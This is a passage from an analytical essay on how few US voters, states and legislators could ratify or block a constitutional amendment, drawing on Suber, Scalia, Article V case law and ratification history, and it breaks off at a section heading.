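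Congress has admitted states for political advantage before. Nevada joined on 31 October 1864, eight days before the presidential election. "Pack the Union", quoted in The Universe of Discourse's *A serious proposal to exploit the loophole in the U.S. Constitution* (2020), argues that Republicans feared Lincoln would lose and lacked the votes to pass the Thirteenth Amendment, so they made a state out of a territory of 6,857 people. The Columbia Heights neighborhood of Washington, DC, has more than four times that many people, according to Washingtonian's *Harvard Law Review Article Advocates Turning DC's Neighborhoods Into 127 States* (2020).

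The comparison understates Nevada's population because it uses the 1860 census count of 6,857, taken early in the silver rush. By 1870 the state had about 42,000 people. Nevada's admission as the thirty-sixth state still helped the amendment's supporters. Three-quarters of either 35 or 36 states, rounded up, is 27, so the number of ratifications needed stayed the same while the number of states that might ratify rose by one. Nevada ratified in February 1865.

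Republicans had less success with Colorado, which became a state only in 1876. The territory's voters rejected a state constitution at about the time Nevada joined, and President Andrew Johnson vetoed a later attempt at statehood, according to ThinkProgress' *How Abraham Lincoln Rigged the Senate for Republicans*. Congress admitted six western states between November 1889 and July 1890, and four of them (Wyoming, Montana and the two Dakotas) are among the 13 least populous today.

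An AI-advantaged faction could try to create new states by winning control of Congress and the presidency, instead of campaigning in 13 or 38 state legislatures. Opponents would almost certainly notice, because Congress would have to vote publicly on admitting the states. A later majority could respond by admitting new states of its own, perhaps by dividing a large state whose legislature agreed. But it could not easily remove the states admitted earlier, because the Constitution provides no way to expel a state and those states could block an amendment allowing expulsion.

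## From states to chambers, legislators and voters

The shares of 4.4% to block and 40.4% to ratify reflect only the inequality between states, which Suber calls the "federalist" cause of minority rule. Both shares fall when the calculation includes his "republican" cause, the gap between legislatures and their citizens.

The two causes multiply, so the smallest share of Americans able to ratify an amendment is the share living in the ratifying states times the share of each state's people needed to control its decision. If a quarter of each state's people is enough, the 40.4% becomes about 10%. If all states had equal populations, so that only the second cause operated, 38 states would hold 76% of the people, and a quarter of that is 19%.

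Suber doesn't multiply them, and he expects elections to deter most legislators from defying their voters. But a quarter of a state's voters can prevail even when every legislator follows the majority in his or her own district, and in that case the fear of losing office doesn't prevent it.

### How few voters it takes

In a state with one legislative chamber, 100 districts and 1,000 voters in each district, a group that wins 51 districts by 501 votes to 499 and gets no votes in the other 49 controls the chamber with 25,551 votes out of 100,000. Its opponents have 74,449. With more districts and more voters in each, the winning share gets closer to a quarter, which is half of the voters in half of the districts.

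A quarter of 4.42% is 1.1%, and a quarter of 40.41% is 10.1%. The table shows how each step lowers the minimum.

| Who has to agree | Share able to block | Share able to ratify |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the smallest states | 4.4% | 40.4% |
| A bare majority in each of those states | 2.2% | 20.2% |
| A bare majority in a bare majority of each state's districts | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| The same, if all 50 states had equal populations | 6.5% | 19.0% |

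Some chambers are so small that a bare majority is noticeably more than half. Alaska's Senate has 20 members, so a majority is 11, or 55%. Using the actual sizes of the senates in the 13 smallest states (and of Nebraska's single chamber) raises the blocking share from 1.10% to 1.16%. Unequal districts can lower this share slightly. Courts usually accept state legislative districts whose populations differ by up to 10%, so the least populous half of a state's districts can hold a little less than half of its people.

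Ratifying takes both chambers, and in some states the same quarter of the voters can win both. Each Senate district in Alaska consists of two House districts, so a group with a narrow majority in every House district within 11 Senate districts wins 11 of the 20 senators and 22 of the 40 representatives. Where House and Senate district boundaries cross, the group needs more votes, because the districts it wins for one chamber do not line up with those it needs for the other. The 10.1% is therefore a lower bound, since the group would need a larger share of the voters in some states.

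These voters also have to live in exactly the right places. If the group won 60% of the districts with 60% of the vote in each, it would need 36% of the voters in every state, or 1.6% of Americans to block an amendment and 14.5% to ratify one.

### Justice Scalia's 2 percent

The best-known version of this calculation comes from Justice Antonin Scalia. In a 2013 interview with New York magazine, quoted in ABA Journal's *Scalia*, he said the amendment rule was the one provision of the Constitution he would amend. He said he had "figured it out once" and thought "something like less than 2 percent of the population" could prevent an amendment. He blamed the growing difference in size between states such as California and Rhode Island.

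Scalia repeated the figure in 2014. He took "a bare majority in the smallest states by population", according to the transcript in *Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia, discussing the Art. V Convention in depth*, a collection of his remarks by the campaign group Wolf-PAC. The second row of the table uses this method. On the 2010 census, the latest when he spoke, the 13 smallest states held 4.45% of the 50 states' population, and half of that is 2.2%. No census since 1960 gives a result below 2%.

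The National Constitution Center's *How difficult should the Constitution be to amend* mentions that some people have questioned his calculation. He could have reached his figure by mistakenly stopping at 12 states, which gives 1.9% for 2010. He may instead have counted voters rather than residents, or worked from memory. Either way, his conclusion was right, because he left out a step that would have lowered the figure. One chamber of a state's legislature can refuse an amendment even if most of the state's people do not oppose it, and accounting for districts lowers the minimum to about 1.1%.

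### Turnout, primaries and uncontested seats

The calculation so far counts every resident as a voter. About 12 million of the 15 million people in the 13 smallest states are adults. If half of those adults vote, a quarter of the 6 million votes is 1.5 million, or 0.4% of the population of the 50 states. For ratification, the same assumption gives about 13.5 million votes, or 4%.

In a safe district, whoever wins the dominant party's primary usually wins the seat. If a fifth of adults voted in those primaries, about 600,000 well-placed votes (0.2% of the population) could be enough to nominate the legislators needed to block an amendment, and about 5.4 million (1.6%) to nominate those needed to ratify one. The nominees would still need many more votes in the general election, but most of those would come from people voting for their usual party, whatever they thought of the amendment. In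 most states a candidate needs only more votes than any rival, so a third of the vote may be enough in a three-way race.

The extreme case is a seat with only one candidate, who can win with a single vote. The minimum number of voters is then meaningless, and it is more useful to count the legislators needed.

These figures don't account for the timing of elections, which makes a quick takeover harder. Many state senates elect only about half their members at a time, so a group starting with no seats could not win a majority in one election. Most lower houses are elected every two years, but they have more seats.

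### Why one chamber is enough to block

The 50 legislatures have 99 chambers, because Nebraska has only one. Ratifying an amendment takes every chamber in 38 states, which is 76 chambers, or 75 if Nebraska is among them. Blocking one takes a single chamber in each of 13 states, even if the other chamber votes unanimously to ratify.

Opponents therefore need to win only the easier chamber in each state, while supporters need to win both. The chamber opponents choose can block the amendment without a vote by leaving the resolution in committee. Some legislatures' rules send every ratification resolution to a committee, where a few members can hold it up unless the full chamber takes it back.

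Half of a chamber can usually block ratification because a tied vote fails, but a lieutenant governor can sometimes break the tie. In 1937 the Kansas Senate split 20 to 20 on the Child Labor Amendment, which would have let Congress regulate the work of people under 18, and the lieutenant governor voted in favor. All 20 senators who had voted against it joined a lawsuit to overturn the result. Gehring (2016) explains in *United States Constitutional Amendment Process* that the Supreme Court could not agree on whether it had the authority to decide if the lieutenant governor could vote, so the vote stood. North Dakota's rules expressly allow its lieutenant governor to break such a tie.

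### The fewest legislators able to block

The 13 smallest chambers in the country are all senates. Counting a strict majority in each, 188 senators could withhold ratification in 13 states.

| Senate | Members | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 20 | 11 |
| Delaware | 21 | 11 |
| Nevada | 21 | 11 |
| New Hampshire | 24 | 13 |
| Hawaii | 25 | 13 |
| Utah | 29 | 15 |
| Arizona | 30 | 16 |
| Oregon | 30 | 16 |
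| Vermont | 30 | 16 |
| Texas | 31 | 16 |
| Wyoming | 31 | 16 |
| Any two of Ohio, Tennessee and Wisconsin | 33 each | 17 each |
| **Total** | **358** | **188** |

That is about 2.5% of the country's 7,386 state legislators, few enough for any lobby to study each one, whether or not it has better AI than its rivals.

Only six of these 13 states are among the 13 least populous. Texas is on the list because it has kept its Senate at 31 members while its population has grown, so each senator represents about a million people. Wyoming also has 31 senators, each representing about 19,000. In the 13 least populous states, majorities in the smaller chambers add up to 229 legislators, 41 more than the minimum. These small states may still be the better targets, since a senator with 19,000 constituents probably costs less to elect or defeat than one with a million.

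### The fewest legislators able to ratify

Ratification takes about 2,460 legislators, 13 times as many as it takes to block. That is enough for majorities in every chamber of the 38 states that need the fewest votes, allowing for four states that require more than a simple majority. Nebraska needs only 25 votes, and Alaska and Delaware need 32 each across their two chambers, but the numbers rise quickly after that.

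This list is also not based on population. California, with 40 senators and 80 assembly members, can ratify with 62 votes. New Hampshire, which has a 400-member House, needs 214, more than any other state. The 38 states that can ratify with the fewest legislators' votes therefore include California and leave out New Hampshire.

Congress normally has to propose the amendment first, which takes 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. That brings the total to about 2,820 legislators. Suber supposed in 1987 that 2,000 members of Congress and state legislators would be enough, and noted that this was less than a thousandth of 1% of the population. His figure was probably too low if all members vote, but 2,820 people are still less than that percentage of the population today.

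He also cites three older counts, from when there were 48 states and 36 had to ratify. Senator Henry Ashurst of Arizona told the Senate in 1919 that 4,500 men could "Prussianize the Republic". Ten years later Finis Garrett calculated that the number could not be much below 4,000. In 1930 Selden Bacon, the most spirited critic of letting so few people decide, put it at only 1,300 state legislators.

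Different assumptions about attendance may explain much of this range. If just over half of each chamber's members attended, and just over half of those voted yes, about 1,270 state legislators could ratify an amendment today, close to Bacon's figure. If majorities of the full membership had to agree in all 50 states, along with two-thirds of Congress, the total would be about 4,130, close to Garrett's. Neither total is a good estimate of today's minimum, because the higher one includes 12 states that supporters don't need and the lower one depends on opponents being absent. In many states even their absence would not help, because ratification takes a majority of all elected members. Gehring lists Alaska, Michigan and Nevada among these states.

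### States that require more than a majority

Four states require more than a majority in at least one legislative chamber to ratify an amendment, according to Gehring's list of rules in force in January 2016. Alabama and Illinois require three-fifths of the elected members of each chamber, and Kansas requires two-thirds. Colorado requires two-thirds in its House but only a majority in its Senate.

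Every rule of this kind makes blocking easier. In Kansas, 27 of the 40 senators have to vote yes, so 14 can block. In Alabama, 15 of the 35 senators can block. These two senates would replace the two 33-member chambers in the table above, lowering the smallest number of legislators able to block an amendment from 188 to 183. If tied votes count as refusals, the number falls by up to five more.

The main case on whether such rules are legal is *Dyer v. Blair* (1975), a federal district court decision about the Equal Rights Amendment in Illinois. John Paul Stevens, who joined the Supreme Court later that year, wrote the opinion. He reasoned that ratification expresses a legislature's consent and that each legislature may decide for itself how to give it, so the three-fifths requirement was compatible with Article V.

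By the same reasoning, if the choice belongs to the legislature, a majority that wants to ratify might be able to change the chamber's rule first, even where the state constitution contains the same requirement. The Supreme Court held in *Leser v. Garnett* (1922) that a legislature's power to ratify comes from the federal Constitution and "transcends any limitations sought to be imposed by the people of a state".

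It is also unclear who would settle a dispute over a state that ratified by a simple majority in breach of its own rule. In *Coleman v. Miller* (1939), the case about the Kansas tie, the Supreme Court left some questions about amendments to Congress, but the justices could not agree on how many. The court in *Dyer* thought judges could decide what counts as ratification because "ratification" should mean the same thing for every amendment. Pozen and Schmidt (2021), in *The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V*, count the division of authority between Congress and the courts among many basic questions that Article V leaves open. If an amendment depended on one such state, a friendly Congress might help its supporters more than a few extra votes in the state legislature.

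### *Hawke v. Smith* and the limits on voters

A state cannot let its voters overturn its legislature's ratification of an amendment. In 1918, Ohio's voters amended the state constitution to allow referendums on such ratifications. The legislature ratified the Eighteenth Amendment, which established Prohibition, in early 1919, and voters rejected that decision in November. The Supreme Court ruled in *Hawke v. Smith* (1920) that their vote had no effect.

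The Court gave two reasons. First, ratifying an amendment is an act of assent that the federal Constitution assigns to the legislature, unlike ordinary lawmaking, which the people of a state can reserve for themselves. Second, the framers knew how to require a popular vote when they wanted one, as they did for electing the House of Representatives.

Under *Hawke*, a state cannot replace its legislature's vote on ratification with a binding referendum, so the smallest share able to ratify is 10%. If every state could and did, supporters would need half of the voters in each state instead of a quarter, and the smallest share would be 20%.

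Courts have blocked most other ways for voters to control the decision. Gehring describes provisions in Florida, Illinois and Tennessee that made the legislature wait until after its next election to consider an amendment, which would have let people choose their legislators with the amendment in mind. Courts overturned all three. In the 1990s, campaigners for congressional term limits passed initiatives that instructed legislators to support an amendment and put a label beside the names of those who did not. Colorado's label read "DISREGARDED VOTER INSTRUCTION ON TERM LIMITS". Courts rejected such initiatives in at least seven states because legislators must be free to use their own judgment.

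A state may be able to ask its voters for advice on ratification. Nevada's supreme court allowed a nonbinding vote on the Equal Rights Amendment in 1978, and Justice William Rehnquist refused to stop it. Massachusetts' highest court had rejected a similar proposal 50 years earlier, holding that a vote without legal effect was not a "law" that citizens could initiate. Legislators are free to ignore an advisory vote, but one that goes heavily against an amendment might frighten them out of ratifying it.

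No court has ruled directly on whether a governor can veto a ratification, but federal officials have acted as if governors cannot. When the governor of Arkansas tried to veto his state's ratification of the income tax amendment, the State Department's lawyers advised that the veto had no legal effect, and the Secretary of State counted the ratification. If governors could veto ratifications and legislatures could not override them, as few as 13 governors could block an amendment.

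### How conventions would change the count

Congress sent the repeal of Prohibition to state conventions rather than legislatures on 20 February 1933, and enough states had ratified by 5 December. The State Constitutional Convention Clearinghouse's *State Constitutional Conventions Since 1776* lists 38 states that ratified and one, South Carolina, that voted no. The other nine held no popular election on repeal.

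Suber thinks such conventions come very close to a referendum because people elect the delegates to decide a single issue. He argues that if the delegates also had to vote as they had promised in their campaigns, conventions would prevent the republican type of minority amendment but not the federalist type.

How much a convention raises the minimum depends on how the state chooses its delegates. If each state elected all its delegates in one statewide contest, as Vermont's law provides, a group would need half of the voters rather than a quarter. The shares would double to 2.2% for blocking and 20.2% for ratifying, and Scalia's method would be correct. If delegates came from districts, the shares would stay at about 1.1% and 10.1%. New Mexico's law makes the state's legislators the delegates, even though Congress was trying to avoid legislators by using conventions. Turnout also matters,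 because a special election for delegates could draw fewer voters than a regular one.

A convention also has only one chamber, so opponents cannot stop an amendment by winning the smaller house of a legislature. But a legislature that refused to arrange a convention could keep its state from ratifying, unless Congress found a way to organize the election of delegates itself.

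## The proposal stage as a limit on small-state coalitions

The 38 smallest states, with 40.4% of the population, can ratify an amendment only after Congress or a convention has proposed it. Congress has proposed every amendment so far, and these states have enough votes in the Senate to propose one, but far too few in the House.

### Two-thirds of the Senate and the House

Proposing an amendment takes 67 Senate votes if all 100 senators vote. The 38 smallest states have 76 senators, and even the 34 smallest, with 31.6% of the population, have 68.

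In the House, the 38 smallest states have 178 of the 435 seats, 112 short of the 290 needed if every member votes. States receive House seats according to population, with a minimum of one each, so these states' share of the seats (40.9%) is close to their share of the population (40.4%). The House vote is the only stage of the amendment process that follows population.

The small states would need 112 more representatives to reach 290, which is exactly how many California, New York, Pennsylvania and Illinois have together. If all of them joined, the coalition would include 42 states and 65.4% of the population. Other combinations include a slightly smaller share of the population, but none gets far below 65%.

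Fewer voters than this could elect those representatives, because bare majorities in 290 districts come to about a third of voters nationwide. That is still more than three times the 10.1% that could, in the extreme case, elect enough state legislators to ratify.

Black relied on this stage when he argued in 1963 against letting state legislatures amend the Constitution alone. He thought two-thirds votes in both houses were rough but fair evidence of a national consensus. He also valued the debate in Congress because it was the only time a national body had to consider the amendment. Without the proposal stage, he warned, three-fourths of the legislatures could replace the president with a committee of three or move the capital to Topeka. He admitted that these examples were exaggerated, but they illustrate how much of large states' protection comes from the House.

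### What a quorum does to the minimum

In the *National Prohibition Cases* (1920), the Supreme Court held that proposing an amendment takes two-thirds of the members present in each house, as long as there is a quorum, which is a majority of that house. If only 218 representatives attended, 146 could approve a proposed amendment, and if only 51 senators attended, 34 could.

The 38 smallest states have more than enough members of Congress to supply both numbers, so in theory they could propose an amendment as well as ratify it. The minimum for the whole process would then fall back to 40.4%. The Congressional Research Service's *The Article V Convention to Propose Constitutional Amendments* describes the practice in Congress as requiring two-thirds of members present and voting. On that reading, members who attended but abstained would further lower the number of votes needed.

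The large states could easily prevent a small-state coalition from passing an amendment in the House. Suppose all 178 representatives from the 38 smallest states voted yes and all 257 from the other 12 states were opposed. The supporters would need at least 40 opponents to attend for a quorum, but would fall short of two-thirds if more than 89 attended and voted no. The large-state representatives could therefore defeat the amendment either by turning up to vote against it or by all staying away. The quorum rule matters more in a close vote, where a few absences could decide the result.

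### The convention route

The framers added a second route because they worried that Congress might block amendments. According to GovInfo, George Mason of Virginia raised this concern near the end of the 1787 convention.

The 34 smallest states, which have 31.6% of the population, could make the applications needed for a convention. If each state then had one vote at the convention, 26 states could carry a proposal, and the 26 smallest have about 17.5% of the population. Both groups are among the 38 smallest states, which could therefore apply for a convention, propose an amendment and ratify it without any votes from the other 12. The minimum for the whole route would be 40.4% of the population.

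Low attendance at a convention could reduce the share of Americans needed to propose an amendment, as it could in Congress. Magliocca's *Article V Constitutional Conventions* points out that Rhode Island boycotted the 1787 convention and that a state could probably refuse to attend a new one. If 26 states made a quorum, 14 could pass a proposal, and the 14 smallest have 5% of the population. They would still need 24 more states to ratify it.

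The same legislators might also control every step. According to the Congressional Research Service, some advocates of a convention believe that states may choose their delegates however they like, including by having the legislature appoint them. In that case, the voters who elected majorities in 38 legislatures, as few as 10.1% of the total, could determine the outcome from start to finish. In *Amending the Constitution*, a letter to the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, Black (1972) criticized a bill that gave legislatures most of this control. He compared it to getting a second medical opinion from the same doctor.

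Even this route does not avoid the House completely. Congress has to call the convention, and it decides whether enough valid applications have arrived. States have submitted more than 180 since 1960, on many subjects, and Congress has never found that they met the threshold. According to GovInfo, the Supreme Court is unlikely to order Congress to act. A majority of the House could therefore stop a convention by disputing the applications, though doing so might violate its constitutional duty. Congress could also send the convention's proposals to state conventions for ratification if it distrusted the legislatures.

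By 1969, 33 of the 34 states needed to call a convention had applied for one on legislative apportionment, in response to *Reynolds v. Sims*, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Convention for Proposing Amendments*. Many of the applications came from legislatures that had not yet been reapportioned. If one more state had applied, a convention might have considered restoring the unequal districts that had helped elect those legislators. The best-supported recent campaign, for a "Convention of States" to limit federal power and congressional terms, has the support of 19 states by Magliocca's count.

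### Would each state have one vote?

Nobody knows what voting rule a convention would use, and Article V does not specify one. James Madison raised the problem when the framers discussed the idea, asking "By what rule decide?"

Supporters of one vote per state rely mainly on precedent. The 1787 convention voted that way, and Article V gives states equal weight in applying for a convention and in ratifying. The Independence Institute's *No, a Convention of States Could Not Change the “One State/One Vote” Rule* counts at least 42 conventions of states and colonies over more than 350 years. It finds attempts to abandon equal voting at only three, and all failed. It also argues that a future convention would never change the rule. Only 17 states have more people than the average state, so at least nine of the others would have to vote to reduce their own power.

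That last argument depends on the convention opening with one vote per state, which is the point in dispute. If it opened with votes allocated by population, the 17 states with above-average populations, which contain about 70% of the people, could vote in their own interest to keep that rule.

Opponents say the precedents come from a different kind of union. The American Bar Association argued in 1974 that voting by state made sense when the states were essentially independent, but that it would now be "unconstitutional as well as undemocratic and archaic". Most of the 50 bills on convention procedure that members of Congress introduced between 1968 and 1992 would have had delegates vote individually. Early versions gave each state as many delegates as it had representatives, for a total of 435. Later versions added two per state for its senators, for a total of 535, and some also gave three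 to the District of Columbia. The Senate passed bills in 1971 and 1973, but the House passed neither.

Black objected even to the version with 535 delegates. Small states already had equal votes in applying for a convention and in ratifying its proposals, so he saw no reason to give them extra weight at the convention itself. Doing so, he wrote, would add to "already loaded dice". When Congress proposes an amendment, by contrast, the House offsets the small states' advantage in the Senate.

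With 535 delegates, the 38 smallest states would have 254, 14 short of a simple majority. Adding New Jersey's 14 delegates would give the coalition that majority and raise its share of the population from 40.4% to 43.2%. A two-thirds requirement, which the later bills generally included, would make a proposal much harder to pass.

| How the amendment is proposed | Votes needed | Votes the 38 smallest states have | Smallest share able to propose and ratify |
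|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, with every member voting | 67 senators, 290 representatives | 76 senators, 178 representatives | about 65% |
| Congress, with a bare quorum | 34 senators, 146 representatives | 76 senators, 178 representatives | 40.4% |
| Convention, one vote per state | 26 | 38 | 40.4% |
| Convention, majority of 535 delegates | 268 | 254 | about 43% |
| Convention, majority of 435 delegates | 218 | 178 | just under 50% |
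| Convention, two-thirds of 535 delegates | 357 | 254 | about 61% |
| Convention, two-thirds of 435 delegates | 290 | 178 | about 65% |

Each share is the percentage of Americans who live in the states and districts whose representatives or delegates would have to agree. For an amendment proposed by Congress, the realistic minimum is about 65%. The 40.4% figure applies to the whole process only if the convention gives each state one vote or if Congress votes with half its members absent.

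It is also unclear who would choose the convention's rule. A House Judiciary Committee study in 1993 found that scholars broadly agreed that Congress could fill the gaps in Article V. The constitutional scholar Russell Caplan, however, thought that the convention alone could raise the required majority above one-half. Some state applications have insisted on equal representation, but Magliocca doubts that states could enforce such a condition. Passing a law in advance might not settle the matter either. Black argued that one Congress cannot bind a later one on a constitutional question of this kind.

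One vote per state has more historical precedent, but it is not certain. The House would have a strong incentive to demand voting by population before agreeing to a convention, because most of its members come from large states. The small states could respond that Article V gives Congress no power to attach that condition. This dispute could delay the convention for years, even if 34 states had validly applied.

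The Congressional Research Service also notes that, if each state had one vote, nobody has settled whether a delegation would need a majority or only a plurality to cast it, or what would happen if the delegation split evenly. If a tied delegation lost its vote, a few delegates in closely divided states could prevent a proposal from reaching 26 votes.

### Where blocking takes the fewest people

Supporters of an amendment have to win at every stage, so the stage that requires the largest share of the population sets their minimum. Opponents can block it by winning at whichever stage requires the smallest share.

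| Stage | Number needed to block | Smallest share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, with every member voting | 34 senators, from 17 states | 7.4% |
| House, with every member voting | 146 representatives | about 32% |
| Applications for a convention | 17 state legislatures | 7.4% |
| Convention, one vote per state | 25 states | 16.1% |
| Ratification | 13 states | 4.4% |

A smaller share of the population can block an amendment at ratification than at proposal. The 13 smallest states have only 26 senators and 21 representatives, too few to stop a proposal in either house of Congress when all members attend, but they can stop the same amendment once it reaches the states.

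The House is by far the hardest place for small states to block an amendment. Blocking one there takes 146 representatives when everyone votes, and the same number could pass one with a bare quorum. If some members are absent, fewer opponents are enough, because they only need to be more than a third of those voting.

Measured by the number of officials rather than residents, the smallest group that can block an amendment is the 34 senators needed to stop a proposal. Blocking ratification takes roughly 180 state legislators spread over 13 states. The filibuster doesn't lower the number of senators needed, because it takes 41 to prevent a vote on most bills. But a U.S. senator is a much more prominent target than a state legislator, and the 34 would have to come from at least 17 states.

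If a proposal is defeated in Congress, its supporters can try again there or seek a convention. If they succeed by either route, opponents in 13 states can still block the amendment at ratification. The minimum blocking share is therefore 4.4% whether an amendment comes from Congress or a convention, and whatever voting rule a convention adopts.

The same 13 states can also block the repeal of an amendment, which was one of Black's objections to the 1963 plan. If the country later regretted the change, states with less than a twentieth of the population could keep it in place.

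## Who has actually ratified and blocked amendments

States that together hold less than half the population have never ratified an amendment on their own, although there have been enough of them to do so for most of the time since 1820. The smallest states have never combined to block one either.

### The population behind each ratification

Suber's *Table 2. The Possibility of Federalist Minority Amendment* (1987) covers the Eleventh through Twenty-Sixth Amendments. For each one, Suber lists the states in the order they ratified, up to the state that completed the three-fourths needed for ratification. He then divides the combined population of those states, usually from the previous census, by the population of all the states entitled to vote.

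He also gives the share for all the states that eventually ratified, but that figure is less informative because states often ratify after an amendment has become law. According to *Beyond the Supermajority*, every state that was in the Union at the time has now ratified the Thirteenth, Fourteenth, Fifteenth and Nineteenth Amendments. States that haven't ratified an amendment don't always oppose it. WUKY (2013) reports that Massachusetts, Georgia and Connecticut did not ratify the Bill of Rights until 1939. Once enough states had ratified the repeal of Prohibition in 1933, hardly any of the others voted on it.

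Suber's average is 79.6% when counting only the first three-fourths of states to ratify. His lowest figure is 62.5%, for the Eighteenth Amendment (Prohibition), followed by 70.3% for the Twenty-Fifth, on presidential disability and succession. All the others are above 75%.

Several of these figures are wrong, including the lowest. Suber's list for the Eighteenth Amendment leaves out Illinois and Indiana, which both ratified on 14 January 1919, two days before the amendment reached 36 states. Counting them instead of Missouri and Wyoming, the last two states he counts, raises the share to about 68%. For the Fifteenth Amendment, he leaves out Alabama and stops at 27 states instead of 28. For the Twentieth, he counts 39 states instead of 36, probably because four states ratified on the deciding day. His total for the Thirteenth is too high by exactly the population of Mississippi, which had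 rejected the amendment.

The table leaves out the Eleventh and Twelfth Amendments, which date from before a minority could ratify.

| Amendment | Ratified | Suber's share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13th (abolition of slavery) | 1865 | 88% | 85% |
| 14th (citizenship, equal protection) | 1868 | 78% | 78% |
| 15th (race and the vote) | 1870 | 82% | 84% |
| 16th (income tax) | 1913 | 79% | 79% |
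| 17th (election of senators) | 1913 | 81% | 81% |
| 18th (Prohibition) | 1919 | 63% | 68% |
| 19th (votes for women) | 1920 | 81% | 81% |
| 20th (start of federal terms) | 1933 | 89% | 80% |
| 21st (repeal of Prohibition) | 1933 | 83% | 83% |
| 22nd (presidential term limit) | 1951 | 80% | 80% |
| 23rd (electors for the District) | 1961 | 76% | 76% |
| 24th (poll taxes) | 1964 | 78% | 78% |
| 25th (presidential disability) | 1967 | 70% | 70% |
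| 26th (voting at 18) | 1971 | 86% | 86% |
| 27th (congressional pay) | 1992 | – | 60% |

The Twenty-Seventh Amendment, ratified after Suber wrote, has the lowest share of all by his method. The 38 states thought to have completed ratification when Michigan voted on 7 May 1992 held 59.8% of the population in the 1990 census. But officials had overlooked Kentucky's 1792 ratification. With Kentucky counted, the amendment reached 38 states two days earlier, without Michigan, and the share falls to 57.6%.

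Many large states supported this amendment too. California, New York, Pennsylvania, Illinois and New Jersey were not among the first 38 states to ratify, but New Jersey ratified on the same day as Michigan, Illinois five days later and California in June. By the end of June the ratifying states held 81% of the population. Similarly, Ohio, Illinois, Texas and Florida all ratified the Twenty-Fifth Amendment within four months of its taking effect. The lowest shares mostly come from popular amendments that some large states' legislatures were slow to take up.

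With these corrections and the Twenty-Seventh included, the average is about 78%, close to the 76% of Americans that 38 randomly chosen states contain on average today. By a rough calculation, fewer than one in a thousand such groups would contain less than half. So even if nothing prevented states with a minority of the population from ratifying an amendment, we would not expect to find this among 15 amendments unless somebody had deliberately assembled such a group of states.

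### Which states have blocked amendments

Six of the 33 proposals that Congress sent to the states have failed. Suber looked for what he calls a "superminority veto", in which the states that refuse an amendment hold less than a quarter of the population. He found none, but the older proposals had no deadline, so it is hard to say which states blocked them.

The best-documented failure is the Equal Rights Amendment (ERA), which would have prohibited discrimination based on sex. When its extended deadline expired on 30 June 1982, 35 states had ratified it, three fewer than it needed. The other 15 states held 28% of the population in the 1970 census and 30% in the 1980 census.

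Some of the 35 states had also tried to withdraw their ratifications. Suber counts three (Idaho, Nebraska and Tennessee), and his table gives the other 32 states 69.02% of the 1980 population. This is the 1970 figure, repeated by mistake. The populations he lists for 1980 (151.3 million out of 225.9 million) give 67.0%. Kentucky also voted to rescind, and South Dakota voted to let its ratification lapse at the original 1979 deadline. Excluding these two states as well lowers the share to about 65%.

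The smallest states did not defeat the ERA. Of the 13 least populous states in 1980, all but Nevada had ratified it, though the number falls from twelve to ten if the withdrawals by Idaho and South Dakota are valid. Suber admitted in 1999 that when he began his research, in the amendment's last months, he was sure that thinly populated rural states were overruling a few giant ones. He also thought he had read a poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans supported the amendment, but he later found that no such poll existed.

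He still believed that the rule explained part of the result, because most of the states that refused were lightly populated. But the 15 states that refused made up 30% of the states and held 30% of the population, so their average population was the same as that of the other states. They included Illinois and Florida, two of the seven most populous states, and most of the rest were medium-sized Southern states.

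Fifteen states refused to ratify the ERA, two more than were needed to block it. If Illinois and Florida had ratified, the amendment would still have been one state short, blocked by 13 states with only about 20% of the population. That would have been a superminority veto by Suber's definition. Illinois came close to ratifying. Its Senate voted 31 to 27 in favor in June 1982, but its rules required three-fifths (Strickland 2025, *Who Stopped the Equal Rights Amendment?*).

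Nevada, Illinois and Virginia voted to ratify between 2017 and 2020, long after the deadline. They brought the number of states that have ratified at some point to 38, which together have about 74% of today's population. It is still disputed whether the late ratifications and the earlier withdrawals count.

Two other failures had much broader opposition. Only 28 of the 48 states ratified the Child Labor Amendment of 1924, and the other 20, which included New York, held about 44% of the population in 1930. A 1978 proposal to give the District of Columbia full representation in Congress, which Suber's list of failures leaves out, expired in 1985 with only 16 states having ratified it. The other 34 held about 71% of the population.

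The repeal of Prohibition came closer than either to being blocked by a small share of the people. Ten states never ratified it: the two Carolinas, Georgia, Mississippi, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Kansas, Nebraska and the two Dakotas. They held 15.5% of the population in 1930, and three more states could have stopped it. Schaller's *Democracy at Rest* uses county results from the delegate elections to show that Congress chose ratification by convention for strategic reasons.

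A list of failures also leaves out proposed amendments that never reached the states, and small states may have had the most influence over those. In 1969 the House voted 338 to 70 to replace the Electoral College with a national popular vote. A filibuster stopped the proposal in the Senate the next year, so nobody found out whether 13 small states would have refused to ratify it.

### Do small states vote differently?

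Suber expected the ratification rule to help amendments popular in rural states, such as a balanced-budget requirement, school prayer or a ban on most abortions, and to hurt a new ERA. None of the first three has reached the states, so his prediction remains mostly untested. A simpler test is to count, from his lists, how often the smallest states were among the first three-fourths to ratify.

Five amendments have been ratified since the Union reached 50 states. The 13 smallest states at the time were among the first 38 to ratify in 54 of 65 cases (83%), and the 12 largest were in 44 of 60 (73%). If size made no difference, the expected share would be 76% for both groups. Small states have therefore been slightly quicker to ratify than large ones, although with only five amendments the difference could easily be due to chance. At most four of the 13 smallest were missing from the first 38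 on any of the five, and a small-state block would need all 13.

Studies of particular amendments mostly find that local interests affected how states voted. Strickland summarizes several. States with more veterans and more agriculture approved the income tax amendment sooner. Urban and Catholic populations may have helped repeal Prohibition, while Catholic and farming organizations may have undermined the Child Labor Amendment. Some small states have a lot of farming, but so do Texas and California. These studies used such characteristics as stand-ins for lobbying, which they didn't observe directly, so they show which kinds of states ratified more clearly than why.

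Strickland used lobbyist registrations from 374 legislative sessions between 1969 and 1982 and 6,952 votes by state legislators on the ERA. Women and nonwhite legislators were more likely to vote for it, regardless of party. The number of lobbyists registered for or against the amendment correlated with Republicans' votes but not Democrats'. He concludes that these lobbyists probably did not change the outcome.

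He also found that lobbyists concentrated on the states they thought most likely to approve. By 1977 ERAmerica, the main coalition in favor, had identified Florida, Illinois, Missouri, Nevada, North Carolina and Oklahoma as its best prospects. Only Nevada was among the smallest states, which made sense because most of the other small states had already ratified. Thirty states had ratified within a year of the proposal. We can learn little from the ERA campaign about whether small states are easier to persuade, since neither side chose its targets for their size.

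### Why the smallest states have not acted together

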